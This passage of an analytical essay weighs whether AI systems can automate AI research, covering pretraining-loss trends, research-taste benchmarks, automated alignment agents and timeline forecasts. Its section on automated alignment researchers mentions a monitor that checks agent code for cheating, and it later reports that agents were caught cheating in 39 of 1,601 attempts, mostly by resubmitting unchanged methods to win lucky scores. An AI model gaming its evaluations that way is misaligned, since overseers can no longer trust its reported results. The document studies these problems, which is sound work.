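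Reasoning models are a second possible example of a large idea. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that capabilities began to improve faster on most of its measures around the time these models appeared. But developers started using written-out reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months, so it is hard to credit any one of them with the change. All three also had precedents.

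### The fall in pretraining loss

A more recent acceleration shows how hard it is to infer the size of the ideas from the size of the gain. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm and averages the results:

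loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.022 raises the probability a model typically gives the correct token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%.

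In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI's progress came from a backlog of ordinary work rather than a major new idea. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could quickly apply two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but it fits the timing. Raschka also expects some gains in pretraining to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include in the training text.

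The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period. He thinks the acceleration is probably real. But the same figures changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later training greatly improved models in that time. Kaplan likewise points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. METR tentatively suggests that broader indexes of capability did not speed up along with the loss because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, as summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

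In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If so, the field may be able to make a lot of progress by improving that process before it needs a new basic assumption. That would make AI research in 2026 a good example of Kuhn's normal science.

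### How much of the loop can agents do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Performance varied a lot between types of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

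This unevenness does not seem to come from a shortage of transformational ideas, since the agents did worst at writing fast, reliable code for existing models, which is difficult engineering within known rules. The figures also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. If people still decide what to study, a rising success rate shows little about whether agents could do so.

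Agents often needed help with longer tasks. In OpenAI's September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A person who redirects an agent halfway through may be supplying the judgement the agent lacks.

### Automated alignment researchers

An experiment at Anthropic let agents go round the whole loop by themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten ways in which models behave badly, such as deceiving people or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each problem, they set up five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked like this:

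1. They read a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents.
2. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result.
3. A monitor checked the code for cheating, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model on several tests, and the agent tried again.

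The score was a geometric mean, so a method that fixed one test completely but did nothing for another scored zero. The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the people, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea, could not test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck.

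A second comparison is more informative about practitioner experience. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. On these problems, the researchers' sense of where to begin gave the agents no advantage over what they could get from the literature and their own trials.

The agents' ideas were not very original. Almost all (98%) of their methods for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from an influential 2023 paper. When the researchers made two agents propose only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the scores on the main tests were as good or better. In a separate audit of behaviour, the novel method did much better on one problem and worse on the other. So the agents could produce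 novel methods when required to, but those methods weren't clearly better.

All of this relied on tests that people had already written. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that important parts of alignment research are "fuzzy" and hard to supervise. An agent's argument that a powerful new model is safe could look convincing and still contain mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. A new concept might help most in deciding what a test should measure, which these agents did not have to do.

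### Do models have research taste?

Research taste is skill at choosing which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured one part of it by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores, and the test included only pairs where they had a strong preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

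A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts. Fable 5 scored 60%, which is at the edge of that range, so its score is only weak evidence that it can do the task.

Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure. Experts in 2016 might have preferred many proposals to one that removed word-by-word reading from translation systems. The same problem affects *IdeaTaste* (2026), which scores models by how closely their proposals match what a research community goes on to study. Across more than 90,000 proposals, models fell well short. They were fairly good at finding the directions that people worked on, but worse at turning those directions into concrete approaches. But experts also reviewed a sample without knowing the source of each idea, and they gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. So when the models departed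 from the community, their ideas mostly looked weak, rather than like good ideas the community had missed.

Models do much better when experiments can show who is right. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Participants only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote the code for everyone, so good programmers had no advantage. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one chip.

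Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each participant needed to reach the same score. If the best expert took 40 hours and a model took 20, the model would have a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt with this model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The experts still had some useful habits that Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model, lacked. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck. Clear scores also seemed to help the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance.

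They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas, using an AI model to search the literature. Neither these nor the human experts' submissions contained a new structural component. Of the human experts' submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. The tasks are therefore a poor test of whether models can invent, but they show that both people and models can make measurable progress without inventing.

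These tests suggest that models are weak at judging proposals on paper but strong at improving them with quick feedback. We would expect this if experiencing the consequences of a proposal can make up for a lack of practitioner experience, at least on small problems with clear scores.

### Learning taste from results

A model might learn taste from the results of many past experiments. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it. Unlike a model trained on experts' preferences, the forecaster could learn to favour an idea that experts dislike.

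Current models can already do some of this. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. The best models' errors were about halfway between those from always predicting no change in score and the minimum that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result can skip it and use the computing power for one whose result is less certain.

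Scores can also mislead a system that learns from them. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A forecaster would need repeated runs to distinguish good methods from lucky ones, which adds to the cost.

Computing power seriously limits experiments on large models. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, one of Chen and colleagues' half-hour training runs takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. A single run of 10²⁶ operations uses as much computing power as about 140 million of those runs. Laboratories can therefore collect a huge number of results from small models but very few from the largest ones. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

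A forecaster trained mainly on small experiments might undervalue ideas like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Researchers can partly avoid this by testing an idea at several scales and looking at the trend. If the gain in Davidson's example grew by the same factor with every tenfold increase in computing power, it would be 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations, 1.4 at 10²¹ and 1.8 at 10²². All three runs together would use about a thousandth as much computing power as one at 10²⁵, where the gain reaches 4.

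This works only if the idea already helps a little in small models. Davidson points out that some innovations hurt performance at small scale and help only at large scale. Small experiments would count against such an idea, and someone would have to commit a large share of a laboratory's computing power to it despite those results.

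## What follows for forecasts of automated AI research?

Research taste includes deciding which ideas deserve an expensive training run. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario "AI 2027", treats taste and coding as the two skills that AI systems need before they can replace human AI researchers. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains how the group uses progress in these skills to forecast dates.

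### From coding to superintelligence

The model has three stages:

1. AI systems get better at coding until one can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. The forecasters call this an Automated Coder.
2. AI systems improve their taste until one matches the best human researcher. The company then has a Superhuman AI Researcher, and no longer needs human ones.
3. AI systems improve themselves without human help. They may overtake the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and go on to superintelligence, or progress may fizzle out until the company gets more computing power.

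Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, but only until it runs out of computing power. Better taste gets more value out of each experiment, so it keeps helping after that point.

To predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, the group first extrapolated METR's time horizons, which are the lengths of coding tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the result depends too much on one uncertain parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it could move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that extrapolates how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that the speed-up minus one keeps doubling.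 If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, that number is 0.5, and three doublings would raise it to 4, making them five times as fast as without AI.

In the third stage, taste improves but new ideas also become harder to find. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take 20% longer than the one before in the forecasters' median case. In 38% of their simulations, each doubling would instead take less time than the one before. For example, if the first doubling took a year and each later one took 70% as long as the one before, any number of doublings would take less than three years and four months in total. In practice, computing power would also grow, which would help in both cases.

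### Where do new ideas enter the model?

The model has no separate term for transformational ideas. It represents taste as a single scale that continues upwards for AI systems. On this scale, a top researcher gets a few times as much value from each experiment as a median one. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median gets 3.7 times as much value, one nine standard deviations above would get 3.7³, or about 50, times as much. Nobody knows whether this extrapolation is right, because no researcher that far above the median has ever existed.

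On this scale, Einstein differs from a good physicist only in having a higher score. In his early 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf says the main mistake people make is to think of Newton or Einstein as "just scaled-up good students". Wolf had been an excellent student, but found during his doctorate that he was a mediocre researcher, because he struggled to question what he had learned. If he is right about genius, an AI system could move far up the scale without gaining the ability to change a field's assumptions.

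The difficulty of finding ideas also rises smoothly in the model. The model includes no periods when research halts until someone drops a false assumption that everyone shares.

The forecasters know about this gap. Each uses intuition to judge whether current AI lacks "true original thinking", then adjusts the model's dates by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, wonders whether to assign a yearly probability that a new paradigm will change the trend. He is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, since the field has kept overcoming those limits, but he finds it plausible that AI systems are bad at continual learning and that they need too much data. He also expects paradigm shifts soon after automation speeds up research.

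Leaving out a term for new ideas is fairly reasonable for the first two stages. The trends that the group extrapolates already reflect any large ideas the field had in those years, possibly including reasoning models, so the forecast assumes that ideas of this size will keep arriving about as often as before. People came up with the earlier ones and can continue to do so while they still work in the labs. The assumption is weakest in the third stage, when people no longer work there in the model.

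### Is research already speeding up?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing employees. In their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

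According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The public evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, because other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

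METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted this analysis too. A shortage of transformational ideas is one possible bottleneck, and it would be hard to see in advance because research within a paradigm can go very well until the paradigm is nearly exhausted.

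Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra also says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It can compound only while AI systems can also speed up whichever part of research is slowest at the time.

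### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project's forecasts had already shifted a lot before METR's assessment. In December 2025, the group's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

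METR's figures then led to a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

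They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Keeping only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

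These dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several rely on recent data from Anthropic, and all assume that research will continue much as it has, or faster. If AI research is about to need a kind of idea that AI systems cannot have, all these dates are too early.

The February date also depends on a debatable claim about taste. In the median simulation behind it, AI systems matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. Current systems do well at choosing experiments with quick, clear results, but on TASTE's pairs of written proposals the best model did barely better than guessing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November tests, which included tasks that call for more judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of the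 evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Designing a good evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, which is closer to asking a new question than to answering an old one. One explanation for both findings is that the acceleration comes mainly from coding and running experiments. If so, the simulations that match the acceleration may overestimate AI systems' taste and therefore predict the Superhuman AI Researcher too early.

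### OpenAI's March 2028 goal

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it said it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions. So the remaining step depends largely on taste in choosing questions, the research skill for which there is the least evidence in current models.

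OpenAI's goal is still more modest than a Superhuman AI Researcher, because OpenAI says its system will work "under human supervision". A supervisor who reads twenty proposed questions and approves two is contributing taste. OpenAI could therefore reach its goal on time even if people remain necessary.

### The early sceptics

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said that most scenarios with full automation of AI research before 2028 would involve a fairly large breakthrough that broke the existing trend. Progress at Anthropic has since sped up without any publicly known breakthrough of this kind. Full automation has not arrived, so the forecast could still prove right, but that looks less likely than it did.

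Forecasters can also expect a later date without thinking any idea is missing. METR's simpler model, which treats taste and coding as a single skill, puts 99% automation at about 2032. It was published in February 2026, before the acceleration at Anthropic became clear.

Wolf's argument was about the kind of progress. He wrote that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts, and called them "yes-men on servers". The same month, Abram Demski and Cole Wyeth asked on LessWrong whether language models had produced any novel insights. Wyeth had argued that the models had not proved a theorem anyone cared about.

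These claims about what models had done went out of date within two years, when Claude produced its August and November proofs about the zeta function. AI systems also disproved well-known conjectures, which a yes-man would have been more likely to try to confirm.

Wolf's view of what would count as a revolution has held up better. He expected a model to produce an unusually elegant mathematical proof soon, and said in advance that he would not call it a paradigm shift. He wanted to see a model produce the question "What if everyone is wrong about this?" when nobody had suggested it. In mathematics, his example was a connection between unrelated fields that opens up a new area of research. Fortune (2025) reports that in June 2025 he compared this to inventing Go instead of mastering it. The AI results of 2026 do not clearly meet that standard, since nearly all of them were answers to questions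 people had posed.

So even when models had never done something, that was a poor guide to what they would do next. Wolf could also be right about original questions but wrong about what this means for forecasts, because an AI company already has many questions to work on. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* says that its Anthropic researchers have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. A lack of new questions will slow AI research only when the existing ones run low.

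Some commentators have changed their minds. Dwarkesh Patel, whose 2025 interview with Sutton explored the limits of imitation, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

### Two calculations

Invented numbers can show how much a continuing need for people, or for new ideas, would matter. Neither of these calculations is a forecast.

#### If part of the work cannot speed up

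Suppose that AI cannot speed up a share s of research time, such as the time people spend choosing directions, and that the rest runs k times faster. The overall speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If k is 20 and s is 5%, the speed-up is 1 / (0.05 + 0.0475), or about 10. If s is 20%, it is 1 / (0.2 + 0.04), or about 4. Even with infinitely fast AI, the speed-up could not exceed 1/s, which is 20 in the first case and 5 in the second.

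The same arithmetic comes up in a discussion of an estimate by METR's Thomas Kwa of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. If half their work isn't coding and can't go any faster, faster coding can at most double their output.

The formula also shows why we can infer little about the final limit from an early acceleration. If k is 20, an overall speed-up of 1.7 implies that s is about 57%. A company's research could therefore accelerate as much as Lifland and colleagues calculated while AI had no effect on more than half of its research time.

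The share could change, though. Researchers can shift towards projects that need less of their attention, or hand over more decisions, and either would lower s. Computing power could become the new limit, which would have the opposite effect. The formula also treats progress as depending only on researchers' time. Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

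#### If progress waits for one idea

Now suppose that AI research cannot reach full automation without one new idea, and that such ideas arrive at random, on average once in ten years. The chance that one arrives within t years is

1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance of such an idea arriving within three years is about 26%. If AI makes such ideas five times as frequent, the average wait falls from ten years to two, and the chance of one within three years rises to 78%. If progress needs two such ideas, the chance of getting both within three years is about 4% at the old rate and 44% at the faster one.

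AI systems might raise the rate of paradigm shifts without having any of the ideas themselves, by testing people's unlikely proposals sooner or turning up more anomalies for people to explain. Kokotajlo expects paradigm shifts to follow automation, which assumes that the rate will rise a lot. Nobody has measured the rate, but Wolf guesses that paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year across all of science, so one in ten years may be an overestimate for a single field.

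A forecaster also has to decide how likely it is that an idea is missing at all. Suppose they see a 60% chance of automated research within three years if nothing is missing, and a 25% chance that something is. If the idea would arrive independently of the other work, their overall chance is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 60% × 26% ≈ 49%

With the faster rate, it is about 57%. A moderate suspicion that AI research needs a new idea therefore justifies a somewhat later forecast, but not dismissing early dates. Only someone who is fairly confident that an idea is missing, and that AI will not help find it, should expect a long delay.

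### What would each kind of experience change?

If ordinary research within current assumptions can produce a Superhuman AI Researcher, its arrival date doesn't depend on whether transformational ideas require experience. If AI research does need such ideas, the effect on that date depends on which kind of experience they require.

#### Bodily experience: no change for AI research

Zahavy does not extend his argument about bodies to computer science, so the forecasts for the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher would stay the same even if he is right about physics.

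Other fields could be affected. To count as having overtaken top experts, an AI system must first match them at virtually all cognitive tasks, and inventing physical theories might remain an exception. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, also expects automated hardware research to speed up the model's last stage. If better hardware required a new physical theory, a person might have to supply it. Most chip improvements are engineering within known physics, so this would probably matter little at first.

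#### Experience of consequences: a delay at most

AI agents can already get this experience in software. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and try again. The agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. So for research with quick experiments, the need for experience would not change the forecasts.

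Automated AI research could take longer to arrive if a researcher also has to be permanently changed by experience, as people are over a career, because AI systems would then need better continual learning. Kokotajlo thinks human-level continual learning could be only a few years away, and isn't sure automated AI research needs it. A company could instead update its models regularly, let them learn from everything its agents do, and give each agent a large store of notes.

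The largest training runs would remain a problem because there are so few of them, but human researchers have had the same few to learn from.

#### Practitioner experience: a delay or a continuing human role

Experience in the sense of practitioner experience matters most for the forecasts. The second stage of the AI Futures Project's model already allows time for AI systems to acquire taste. If they can learn it from records, chat logs and the results of their own experiments, the need for practitioner experience means a delay, which the model is meant to estimate.

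If AI systems can acquire it only by belonging to a community that will not or cannot admit them, the Superhuman AI Researcher will never arrive. People would go on choosing research directions, and the time this takes would limit the speedup, as in the first calculation. If the choices took 5% of research time, AI could still make research up to 20 times as fast, given enough computing power. Automated Coders and OpenAI's supervised researcher could still arrive on schedule. Progress could therefore be very fast even if people keep a role in research, which many who make this argument do not seem to expect.

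#### Conscious experience: a ceiling, or no change

If only conscious thinkers can have transformational ideas, and AI systems are not conscious, then automated research would eventually have to wait for people to supply those ideas, as in the second calculation. This limit would be most visible after companies had dismissed their human researchers, because hardly anyone in the field would be left to supply them.

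The forecasts would not change if AI systems turned out to be conscious, or if consciousness made no difference to what a thinker can discover. Nobody has identified a step in AI research that requires consciousness. A forecaster who takes seriously the possibility that some step does could lower the chance of the third stage a little, but has no reason to change the dates for the first two, because people still come up with the ideas in those stages.
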